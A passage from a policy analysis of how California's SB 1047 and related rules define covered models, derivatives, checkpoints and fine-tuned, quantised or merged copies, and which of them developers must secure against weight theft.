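The other problem with the April definition was that derivatives were exempt from most duties, including the security duty, which applied only to a covered model "that is not a derivative model". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that a developer could train a model, copy it unchanged to different hardware, and treat the copy as exempt. The security duty would then not cover the copy, even though it would be as useful to a thief as the original.

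The committee's amendments closed that loophole by creating the term "covered model derivative" and making developers responsible for derivatives as well as the original. They also replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold: a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations became a new covered model, and responsibility passed to whoever fine-tuned it. A fixed threshold removes the need for the disclosure, but it doesn't scale with the original model's training compute. It equals 30% of the compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but only 3% for one trained with 10²⁷.

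The committee doubted that it had drawn the line in the right place. It cited leaked specifications, which it thought were roughly accurate, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI told customers that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. The original developer would have to guarantee the safety of its model against every fine-tune between those two amounts, and the committee wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". To address this, it let a state agency revise the compute thresholds from 2027.

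If fine-tuning on a few hundred thousand tokens can change what a model does, a copy fine-tuned with little compute can be more dangerous than the original, for instance because someone has trained away its refusals for internal testing. A security mandate's definition of derivatives has to include such copies.

In July, the fine-tuning threshold still had no dollar figure, as summarised by Orrick (2024). According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the Assembly Appropriations Committee added one in August, in a package of amendments that largely followed suggestions from Anthropic. Without it, a startup might one day have crossed the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations on a modest budget as computing got cheaper, and taken on all the duties of a frontier developer. The new $10 million minimum prevented that, and the agency could not change it. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*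 states that anyone who fine-tunes with less than $10 million of compute "is not a developer and has no obligations under the bill".

### The security duty and the four kinds of derivative

The final text of SB 1047 would have required a developer to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place before it began the initial training of a covered model. The protections had to prevent unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, and be appropriate to the model's risks, including attacks by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-resourced adversaries. A court could have judged whether the protections were reasonable, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to publish and follow its own account of its security.

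The duty applied to the covered model and "all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". The California Legislature's enrolled bill, the version it sent to the governor, recognises four kinds of derivative:

1. An unmodified copy of a covered model, such as the weights on the servers of a second data centre.
2. A copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning". The bill defines these modifications broadly, so this includes connecting a copy to new tools or disabling its safeguards without further training.
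3. A copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.
4. A copy combined with other software.

The bill doesn't define "controlled". A developer clearly controls a copy on its own servers, but not one that a stranger downloaded from a public website. It probably also controls a customer's fine-tune that runs on its servers, since it can delete the model. It is less clear whether the developer controls copies held by a cloud partner. The shutdown rules in the California Legislature's June text referred to "custody, control, or possession" and included computers that someone else provided remotely by agreement. The final version dropped those words, so a developer could have argued that its partner controlled the copy.

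The final security duty no longer expressly mentions theft of model weights, but "unauthorized access" is surely broad enough to include it. The definition of a safety incident still listed theft of the weights of a covered model or derivative, if it demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill required developers to report such an incident within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if someone has been.

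Penalties were narrower, because the Attorney General could seek them only if a violation caused specified harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10% of the model's training-compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The specified harms included "theft or misappropriation of property". Read literally, this might have applied to a developer whose carelessness let someone steal its weights, though the drafters may have been thinking of other people's property.

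### Fine-tunes that cost less than $10 million

The item on fine-tuned copies has a flaw. It includes a copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. The definition of a covered model also requires more than $10 million for a fine-tune. Taken together, the two definitions sort fine-tuned copies like this:

| Fine-tuning compute | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
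|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Neither | Derivative |
| Above 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Neither | New covered model |

(A fine-tune that costs more than $10 million and uses exactly 3 × 10²⁵ operations is both, which would be unlikely to trouble anyone.)

If a developer spends $200,000 fine-tuning its covered model for a drug company, the security duty doesn't apply to the new copy unless the item on "other software" does. The copy has been modified, and the modification isn't "unrelated to fine-tuning". It also cost too little to make the copy a fine-tuned derivative or a new covered model. Most fine-tunes would fall into this gap, because hardly anyone spends $10 million on one.

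The bill's wording supports this literal reading. The cost condition appears twice in the definition of a derivative, once for the period before 2027 and once for the period after. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) confirms that the condition was in the amendments of 22 August and remained in the enrolled bill. It could have been meant to address open-weight developers' complaints about being held responsible for strangers' fine-tunes. But under the literal reading, an open-weight developer would still be responsible for a stranger's $30 million fine-tune and not for a $30,000 one. That is backwards, because the stranger who spent $30 million had much more to do with the result.

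Explanations of the bill written at the time suggest that few people thought it exempted cheap fine-tunes. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. thezvi states that fine-tunes under $10 million "are the responsibility of the original developer". The law firm Pillsbury and Inside Global Tech both list fine-tuned models as derivatives without mentioning a minimum cost. None of this binds a court, and the two legal summaries may have been abbreviating.

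The drafting history suggests that the definition of a derivative contains a mistake. In June, neither definition had a cost condition for fine-tuning, and a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations determined which one applied to each fine-tuned copy. By late August, both contained the same cost condition. In the definition of a covered model, it works as intended, exempting anyone who spends less than $10 million. Someone seems to have copied it into the definition of a derivative without reversing it.

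The item on copies "combined with other software" might help fill the gap for deployed models. A fine-tuned copy that answers customers' questions runs inside a larger program that handles requests and filters answers. If that counts as combination, the copy is a derivative however much the tuning cost. But nearly every deployed model would then qualify, and the limits on fine-tuned copies would have little effect, so a court would hesitate to read the item so broadly. The item also helps least against theft, because a thief would copy a weight file from a research storage system, and that file isn't obviously combined with anything.

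A better argument relies on the definition of a covered model, which includes any model "trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. A $200,000 fine-tune could itself be a covered model, because its weights are the product of the original run plus a little more training. This reading would put no duties on a customer who did the tuning, because the bill defines a developer as whoever performs the *initial* training. However, it would make even an unmodified copy a covered model, which would leave little need for a category of derivatives.

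A lawyer could also argue that "the cost of which" refers to the cost of 3 × 10²⁵ operations in general, rather than the cost of the computing that a particular fine-tune used. That much computing cost well over $10 million in 2024, so every fine-tune that used less would qualify, however little it cost. But once the price of 3 × 10²⁵ operations fell below $10 million, no fine-tune would qualify.

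The broader reading, in which cheap fine-tunes are derivatives, is stronger overall. The literal reading leads to results the legislature can't have wanted. Under it, a copy whose safeguards were disabled without training would stay protected, but a copy fine-tuned to the same end for a few hundred dollars would not. Worse, the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to additional data, which describes much of post-training. If that stage cost $8 million, a developer could argue that its flagship product was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The bill also required courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a California judge would probably have followed that instruction here.

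However, a security team has to decide which storage systems to lock down long before anyone sues, and the literal reading would have given a company a plausible excuse to leave out most of its fine-tuned copies. The wording "a fine-tuned copy of a covered model that is not itself a covered model" would fix this by making every fine-tuned copy either a covered model or a derivative.

### What the thresholds cost

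Whether a model met the dollar tests depended on the price of computing. We assume that one GPU (the chip that does most of the training) rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That speed is about 40% of the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip when the legislature debated the bill.

One GPU-hour yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million GPU-hours and costs about $139 million. The table shows the cost at lower prices.

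| Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Cost of 3 × 10²⁵ operations | $100 million buys | $10 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | $42 million | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
| $1.00 | $69 million | $21 million | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| $0.40 | $28 million | $8.3 million | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

Faster chips can produce the same savings. Renting a chip five times as fast for $2 an hour has the same effect as the $0.40 row.

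At $2 an hour, any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations also costs more than $100 million, so the cost test has no effect. At $1.44 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million. Below that price, a model can exceed the compute threshold without exceeding the cost threshold. At $1 an hour, for example, a developer can train a model with 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations and have no duties under the bill.

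thezvi quotes rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at $70 million a few months earlier, or $110 million on older A100 chips. If the lower figure was right, the June amendment raised the real threshold above 10²⁶ operations on the day it appeared, before the legislature voted.

The bill calculated a model's training cost using computing prices at the start of training, so a model that qualified would stay covered as computing got cheaper. A company that trained a model with 10²⁶ operations when computing cost $2 an hour would have to keep guarding it, while a competitor that trained an equally large and probably better model two years later, at $1 an hour, would not have to guard it.

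The bill would also have given developers some discretion in calculating training costs, because it used the average market price of cloud computing "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Using market prices would have stopped a company with its own chips from claiming that its training run had cost almost nothing. But a 10²⁶ run costs $104 million at $1.50 an hour and $97 million at $1.40, and cloud prices vary by much more than ten cents between providers and contracts.

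The state agency could not have corrected the drift. It could have lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, but at $1 an hour a model would still have needed 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection anticipated this, writing that if a 10²⁶ model became both cheap and dangerous, the legislature might have to change the cost figure.

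Falling prices open another gap for large fine-tunes. At $2 an hour, every fine-tune above 3 × 10²⁵ operations costs at least $42 million and is a new covered model. At $0.40, a fine-tune with 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations costs about $8.9 million, which is too little for it to count as a covered model, but it uses too much compute to count as a fine-tuned derivative.

The generous reading of the derivative definition ignores the misplaced cost condition, but to cover this fine-tune, a court would also have to ignore the compute limit, which the fine-tune exceeds. At $0.40, the gap runs from 3 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. At $0.20, it would extend to 7.2 × 10²⁵, more than twice the compute limit. Training runs of this size are large enough to give a model new abilities.

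On the literal reading, the category of fine-tuned derivatives would be empty if compute cost less than about $0.48 an hour. At that price, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost $10 million, so at any lower price a fine-tune within the compute limit would cost too little to qualify.

The agency could have closed the gap for large fine-tunes by raising the fine-tuning threshold each year to the amount of compute $10 million would buy, provided courts accepted the generous reading. It couldn't have fixed a smaller error in the inflation clause, which adjusts dollar amounts in the definition of a covered model but not in the definition of a derivative. After five years of 3% inflation, a fine-tune would have needed to cost $11.6 million to be a covered model, while the figure in the derivative definition would still have been $10 million.

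### Whether price is a sensible test

The first argument for the cost test is that it spares developers with small training budgets the expense of compliance. Annual audits, written protocols and defences against foreign intelligence services are expensive even for a small model. A university laboratory with a $5 million computing budget could be certain that the bill would not apply to its training runs, however well its models performed, because only the legislature could lower the cost threshold.

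The performance test would not have offered that certainty. Suppose methods improve tenfold and the price falls to $0.40. Matching a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations would then take 10²⁵ operations and cost about $2.8 million, which many startups and some universities could afford. Opponents were right that the original definition would eventually have covered these developers. A small team would have had to justify a limited duty exemption and sign the justification under penalty of perjury, though supporters could reply that the exemption would have released harmless models.

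thezvi, who disliked the change, conceded that it might not matter much in practice. The largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million, so anything below that figure would trail a model that somebody had already trained. There is a security version of this argument too: if a state can train an equivalent model for $30 million, it has less reason to steal one.

That reasoning is weaker for attackers who can't raise $30 million or hire people to spend it. Stolen weights are as useful to a criminal group after training costs fall as they were before. The cost of a training run is also a poor guide to what the resulting model can do, and it becomes less reliable each year as methods improve. Distillation makes it less reliable still, because a student model can cheaply acquire abilities that were expensive to develop in the teacher model.

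Under SB 1047's cost test, a fall in cloud prices would also have exempted 10²⁶-operation models in 2027 without a debate or vote in the legislature. The public might not have noticed, since a developer below the threshold had nothing to file.

Training cost is a reasonable basis for choosing which companies to regulate, because it roughly tracks who can afford to comply, but it is a bad basis for choosing which of their files to protect. A developer that has spent $139 million on a training run already has to secure the resulting weights, and it can extend the same controls to a $200,000 fine-tune on the next server at little extra cost. SB 1047 used its $10 million threshold for both purposes. Read literally, its exemption for small fine-tuners also covered a frontier developer's own low-cost fine-tunes.

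## Checkpoints and models still in training

SB 1047 would have required developers to put security in place before they began training a covered model. Most other texts define a model by the compute already used to train it, so it is unclear when they start to apply to a model still in training. Training software saves copies of the model many times a day, and a late copy may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model.

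### What a checkpoint contains

A full checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model takes up 14 TB, or 14 bytes per parameter, while its weights alone take up 2 TB. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure per parameter. Most of the extra 12 TB is the state of the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights during training. After each batch of text, it adjusts each weight using a gradient, which is the correction the batch suggests for that weight.

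| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB | Running the model |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB | Recording corrections too small for 16 bits |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 4 TB | Steadying the direction of each correction |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB | Setting the size of each correction |
| Counters, configuration, list of training data | – | Megabytes | Resuming at the same point |

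Checkpoint size varies a little between systems. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that leaves out the 16-bit weights and rebuilds them on loading, which saves 2 bytes per parameter. The industry benchmarking group MLCommons puts a trillion-parameter checkpoint at 15 TB, but its *Benchmark Suite Results* page gives 18 TB.

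A thief who wants to run the model needs only the 2 TB of 16-bit weights, and can make them by rounding the 32-bit copy if necessary. A thief who wants to continue training would prefer the full 14 TB, but could do so without the optimiser state. People often fine-tune open-weight models this way, because publishers rarely include the optimiser state, and the optimiser builds up new averages during training. A thief who did the same would lose some time and compute. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls the optimiser state essential for restarting, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that training can become unstable without it, but both papers are about developers who want to resume a run without disruption.

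SB 53 defines a model weight partly as a number that helps determine a model's outputs. The running averages stored in a checkpoint don't do that, so more than half of the checkpoint, by size, falls outside the definition. This gap does little harm, because the averages are nearly worthless without the weights.

The configuration is a more serious omission. The checkpoints that Tao and colleagues describe include the run's settings and a manifest of its training data, which together take up less than 0.04 GiB. At the leak rate of 10 megabits per second used earlier, they would take about half a minute to copy. A rival could learn a lot from them even if the weights stored beside them were useless.

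A full checkpoint would take 130 days to copy at that rate, but an intruder who can run programs on the cluster can first compress the weights to 4 bits each and copy those out in under five days. The intruder also has to collect nearly all of the pieces, since each chip saves its own share of the model. The format used by Tao and colleagues labels each piece with its place in the whole so that the developer can resume training on a different number of chips, and those labels would also help a thief with a different cluster.

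### Why a run leaves thousands of copies

How often a developer saves a checkpoint depends mainly on how often the hardware fails. Han and colleagues note that Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. MLCommons assumes that a developer will accept losing about 5% of the progress made between failures, which means saving 20 times per failure. That comes to 155 checkpoints a day on Meta's 16,000 chips, and would come to 967 on 100,000 chips.

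Developers seem to save checkpoints less often than this in practice. Lockwood (2025), in *LLM training in practice*, analysed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 commercial training jobs, an average of about 2,100 per job. He works for VAST Data, which sells storage and drew the figures from its own systems. VAST Data's *Optimizing checkpoint bandwidth for LLM training* gives the example of an 800-billion-parameter run that saved a checkpoint every 40 minutes.

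Keeping 2,100 checkpoints of 14 TB each would take about 29 petabytes, so developers have good reason to delete most of them. A presentation at the Future of Memory and Storage conference distinguishes the latest checkpoints, which the software soon overwrites, from the best-performing ones and from milestones that engineers choose to keep. *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (2026), from the storage industry association SNIA, lists fine-tuning and reuse among the reasons for saving checkpoints. A thief is most likely to find the long-lived copies, which a developer may have moved off the training cluster to wherever researchers want to use them.

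Some copies never reach a disk. In the system designed by Han and colleagues, each machine keeps small, frequent updates in its own memory and a neighbouring machine's, and sends full copies to remote storage less often. It clears the copies in memory only after the corresponding full copy is safely stored. A register of every device that holds parameters would therefore have to list thousands of machines. Inspectors would do better to concentrate on remote storage, because an intruder who can read a training machine's memory can probably reach the live weights anyway.

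### How close a late checkpoint is to the finished model

A standard way to estimate this comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The result is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they built to test it. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

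L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text exactly. The second term is the added loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the added loss from finite training data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments.

If a run stops at 90% of its data, the first two terms don't change, and the third grows by a factor of (1/0.9)^β. With the original exponent of 0.2849, that is an increase of 3.0%.

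However, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit's exponent is 0.3658, which gives 3.9%. The table applies both fits to a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

| Data used | Rise in data-limited loss (original fit / refit) | Rise in total loss (original fit / refit) |
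|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0% / 3.9% | 0.23% / 0.15% |
| 75% | 8.5% / 11% | 0.6% / 0.4% |
| 50% | 22% / 29% | 1.6% / 1.1% |
| 10% | 93% / 132% | 6.9% / 5.0% |

The two fits differ in their details, but in both the last tenth of the data contributes little. According to *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), the correction does not undermine the law's main finding that developers should increase model size and data together. The last tenth may matter even less for many current models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some developers train small models for far longer than the law recommends, because small models are cheap to run. This longer training makes the data term a smaller part of the total loss.

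These figures may understate the gap. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small change in it can hide a large change in a particular skill. The law also assumes the same mixture of data throughout, but developers often save their best data for the end of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) observes that many developers hold back most of their explicit reasoning data until after the main part of pretraining. A checkpoint saved just before they add that data would be weaker than the table suggests.

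The learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights, also affects the comparison. Developers usually start it high to make fast progress, then lower it so that the weights settle. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models whose learning rate had come down by the end of training. They warn that a model partway through a longer schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was designed to end at that point. A 90% checkpoint is therefore somewhat worse than a model whose training was planned to end at 90% of the data.

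How much worse a late checkpoint is than the finished model depends on the learning-rate schedule. If the rate follows a cosine curve from its peak to a tenth of that, it is already about 12% of the peak when training is 90% complete, so lowering it the rest of the way would improve the model little. Other schedules hold the rate high and cut it steeply near the end, and a checkpoint from before the cut performs worse. A thief with a computing cluster could lower the rate while training on other data. Even the last tenth of a 10²⁶-operation run would cost only about $14 million at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed for SB 1047.

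### What post-training adds

Recent evidence mostly suggests that post-training does not create the bulk of a model's abilities, at least in mathematics and coding. If it did, a pretraining checkpoint would be much less useful to a thief.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 that compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did much better on their first attempt. When researchers allowed many attempts, the advantage often disappeared, because the earlier models found many of the same solutions. For example, a pretrained model that solves a problem on 3% of independent attempts would have a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

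A model that often fails is good enough for a thief who can easily tell when it has succeeded. A hacker can have the model attack a piece of software a hundred times and use a program to check which attempts worked. Someone following instructions for growing a pathogen can't test a hundred versions so easily, and would gain more from a model that is usually right the first time.

*Physics of Language Models* also reports that fine-tuning couldn't give a pretrained model the basic retrieval and reasoning skills it lacked unless the fine-tuning ran for about as long as pretraining. The paper recommends including reasoning examples in pretraining from early on. If developers do that, their pretraining checkpoints will become more valuable to thieves.

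It also notes that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making existing behaviour more reliable from expanding the behaviour a model can reach. It argues that which effect occurs depends on the training signal and on whether the model stays close to its starting point, not on the method's name. A mandate can't assume that either effect will dominate, so it should cover checkpoints from both pretraining and post-training. The later ones may have abilities that the pretrained model lacked.

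### The 2023 order and the threshold problem

The United States briefly had a federal reporting rule that covered training as well as finished weights. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

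The companies had to report the physical and cyber protections "taken to assure the integrity of that training process against sophisticated threats". They also had to report who owned and possessed the model weights and what measures protected them. "Integrity" refers to tampering, such as a saboteur altering the training code or poisoning the data, so a company could have met the first requirement without mentioning theft. The second requirement covered theft, but the order set no security standard for either the training process or the weights.

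The order defined a model weight as any parameter in an AI model that helps determine its outputs, which includes the weights in a checkpoint. But until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model that "was trained" using more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That past tense is hard to reconcile with the demand for reports on "ongoing or planned activities". Read literally, the threshold covered no model at a company still planning its first one, even though the company had planned activities to report. A separate rule for cloud providers used "requires" instead, which fits a model in training better.

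In a run planned for 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, a checkpoint saved at 9 × 10²⁵ is below the 10²⁶ threshold, although the developer has finished 82% of the run. SB 53 has a similar gap. A company can become a frontier developer through the compute it intends to use, but it must secure only the weights of frontier models, and a model arguably isn't one until its training has passed 10²⁶ operations.

A thief who can continue training the checkpoint gets a covered model for less than a fifth of the cost of training one from scratch. A developer could fairly argue that a thief who only wants to run the checkpoint gets nothing more capable than a finished model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which legislators chose not to cover. But starting protection only when the run crosses the compute threshold is also impractical, because an intruder who broke in earlier would still be there, and moving a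 live training run to a more secure cluster would be expensive.

The choice of wording produces different results in four cases:

| Case | "Was trained" | "Is intended to be trained" | Duty covering the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy saved at 9 × 10²⁵ in a run planned for 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same copy, set aside for research with no further training | Not covered | Doubtful | Covered |
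| Run planned for 9 × 10²⁵, then extended to 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Covered once past 10²⁶ | Covered from the change of plan | Covered from the change of plan, with all earlier copies |
| Run planned for 2 × 10²⁶ but abandoned at 10²⁴ | Not covered | Doubtful | Covered until deleted or exempted |

The wording "was trained" is the easiest to audit, because the developer can count the operations it has used. It leaves checkpoints uncovered until the run crosses the threshold, which matters most for models that finish just above it. A run planned for 10²⁷ operations crosses a 10²⁶ threshold after a tenth of its training, so nearly all of its valuable checkpoints are covered.

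The phrase "is intended to be trained" closes most of that gap, but applying it requires knowing the developer's plans. An inspector can often find these in the training configuration, because many learning-rate schedules need a planned end point. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters used on each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. If the configuration file schedules 40 trillion tokens for a model that uses 500 billion parameters on each token, the developer intends to use about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the schedule has no fixed end, an inspector would also want to see the budget and the chip reservations.

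Under the wording about intention, a developer could still argue that a copy set aside at 9 × 10²⁵ operations is a separate model that it doesn't intend to train further. The best of the three options is to attach the duty to the training run, which avoids this dispute. The rule could require the developer to protect "all weights saved during any training run for which it has used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ operations", and count post-training as part of the run. The European Commission reaches a similar result by treating a model's life as beginning with the start of its large pretraining run.

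### Copies without safety training and models kept in-house

A pretraining checkpoint won't reliably refuse dangerous requests, but it also won't reliably follow instructions. The most convenient checkpoint for a criminal is one from partway through post-training, when the model has learned to be helpful but hasn't yet learned to refuse. Developers sometimes build such versions on purpose to measure what a model can do without its safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 shows an early version's answers to dangerous questions next to the launched version's refusals.

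The same security standard is probably enough for unsafeguarded copies and the finished model, because a thief can train away the finished model's refusals. CNAS (2023), a US think tank, noted that modifying a model could cost as little as a few hundred dollars. On that estimate, stealing an unsafeguarded copy saves a competent thief a few hundred dollars and some work. The advantage is larger for a buyer who doesn't know how to fine-tune a model. The shared standard is only enough if the unsafeguarded copies actually get it, and they often sit in research storage, which may have more users than the servers that run the product.

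Executive Order 14110 set a good test for this. A model met its definition if someone could easily modify it to show dangerous abilities, even if the version offered to users had safeguards. A mandate with the same test couldn't exempt either an internal copy or the public version just because the public version's safeguards block dangerous requests.

Companies also use some models only internally, perhaps for months before release, or permanently if they judge a model too dangerous to sell. These models may be more capable than anything competitors offer, which makes them more valuable to steal than released models. The word "unreleased" in California's law plainly covers them, but a duty that begins when customers get access does not, and a voluntary review before release could miss them too. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, has urged the NSA to consider internal models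 explicitly when it decides which models the 2026 executive order covers.

### When protection can end

A mandate that covers every checkpoint from the first step of training would include thousands of files not worth stealing. A checkpoint from the first hour of a run can barely form a sentence, so drafters could reasonably exempt it. But the share of the run completed is a poor test for exemption, because a tenth of a 10²⁷-operation run is already 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which many laws start to cover a model.

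A fixed compute threshold works better. The clause could exempt any checkpoint saved before training reaches, say, 10²⁵ operations, as long as the developer has removed the configuration and the data manifest. Without that condition, a developer could leave its training recipe unprotected if it was stored with worthless weights. The threshold would also need regular review as training methods improve.

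Deleting a later checkpoint is the simplest way to end the duty to protect it. A mandate could require developers to delete each one within, for example, 30 days unless someone records a reason to keep it. Developers already have some incentive to do this because storage costs money. If a developer encrypts each checkpoint with a separate key, destroying every copy of that key makes every copy of the checkpoint unreadable, including forgotten backups.

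However, a rule that forced developers to delete every checkpoint would do harm. If a saboteur poisons a training run, the developer needs a clean earlier copy to return to. Investigators may want old checkpoints to find out when a dangerous behaviour first appeared, and safety researchers use them to study how behaviour changes during training. A developer could keep a few dozen milestone checkpoints for these purposes under full protection and delete the other two thousand.

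Publication should also end the duty in some cases. Once a developer has released a model's final weights for anyone to download, a thief usually gains little more from an earlier checkpoint from the same run. A law that protects "unreleased" weights would still cover that checkpoint, because the developer never released it. The law could exempt any checkpoint with less training than a published model from the same run, again provided the configuration and manifest are removed. The exemption shouldn't extend to checkpoints the developer trained further than the published version, or to checkpoints from a separate branch that have abilities the published version lacks.

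## Fine-tuned, compressed and merged copies

Developers keep making derivatives of a model for as long as they sell it, and sometimes merge several into one. A derivative's value to a thief depends on how the developer made it.

### How engineers make each kind of copy

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but in practice the weights may barely move. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool for tracing models' origins, compares a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2 with the original and finds a cosine similarity of 0.9998. On this scale, 1 means two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 means they have nothing in common. A score of 0.9998 corresponds to a change of about 2% relative to the size of the weights. A thief who steals a fine-tune like this gets nearly everything the base model could do, plus the new skill.

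An adapter achieves something similar with far fewer numbers. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables called matrices, which adapter training leaves alone. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, describe the most popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), with one equation per matrix:

W′ = W + BA

W is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product is the same size as W. The rank, r, is small. Training adjusts only B and A.

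A matrix with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns has about 268 million weights. At rank 8, B and A have 131,072 weights each, or 262,144 together, which is 1,024 times fewer. If every matrix in the trillion-weight model had this shape, the whole adapter would have just under a billion weights and take up about 2 GB. Real models mix several shapes, so the reduction varies.

The developer can store the adapter separately or permanently add BA to W. Merging them produces a complete 2 TB model that a thief can run as is. Drafters of a clause exempting "adapters" would therefore need to specify whether the exemption covers separately stored adapters, merged models or both.

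Quantisation is the rounding that produces a 4-bit copy. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so each weight is rounded to one of them. If the values in a block of weights are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. The 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B (an open-weight model from the French company Mistral) that Bin Adil and Aamir examined takes up 4.4 GB, compared with roughly 15 GB at 16 bits. The copy is a little more than a quarter of the 16-bit size because the format also stores scaling information for each block.

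The quantised copy scored 0.998 against its parent, which corresponds to rounding errors of about 6%. Rounding thus changed Mistral's weights about three times as much as fine-tuning had changed Llama's. Yet a quantised model usually behaves much like its parent, while developers fine-tune a model to change how it behaves. How far the weights have moved is a poor measure of what a copy can do, so a statute shouldn't use it to decide when a copy becomes a new model.

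Pruning removes weights, either by setting the least useful ones to zero or by cutting out whole rows and layers to leave a smaller model. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) traced the layers of Meta's 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 back to the layers of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 that Meta had pruned to make them. A model that loses more than half its weights generally works badly until it is trained further, so what a thief gains from stealing it depends mostly on how much of that training the developer has done.

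Merging combines two or more models, usually fine-tunes of the same base, by taking a weighted average of their parameters, with no further training. If one fine-tune is good at coding and another at chemistry, the merged model keeps most of the base's ability and some of each skill, though the skills can interfere with each other.

The table applies all this to the trillion-weight model. The last column is a rough guide, because losses vary by model and task.

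| Copy | Size | What a thief obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune | 2 TB | Nearly all of the base's ability, plus the new skill |
| Adapter in a separate file | 2 GB | Almost nothing without the base; the whole fine-tune with it |
| Adapter added into the weights | 2 TB | The same as a full fine-tune |
| 4-bit copy | 0.5 TB | Most of the ability, with larger losses on some hard tasks |
| Copy pruned by half | 1 TB | Anything from very little to most of the ability, depending on later training |
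| Merge of two fine-tunes | 2 TB | Most of the base's ability and part of each added skill |

### When an adapter is worth stealing

An adapter supplies only the correction BA, so it doesn't work without W. Attaching it to a different model doesn't help, even one with matrices of the same shape, because independently trained models store what they learn in different ways. Bin Adil and Aamir's copy of Mistral-7B scored only 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

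If the base is an open-weight model, though, the thief can download it for free and only needs to steal the adapter. Suppose a biotechnology company trains an adapter for such a model on years of unpublished laboratory results. Everything the company added is in the adapter, a file small enough to copy out within half an hour. An exemption for models built on published weights, like the one in export entry 4E091, could leave the adapter unprotected.

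A closed base also stops protecting its adapters once someone steals the base, and the developer may not know about the theft. It would be simpler for a mandate to require strong security for every adapter that fits a covered model than to require it only when outsiders can get the base. The files are small and easy to encrypt, so the main difficulty would be keeping track of them across thousands of customer accounts.

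### Getting the original back from its copies

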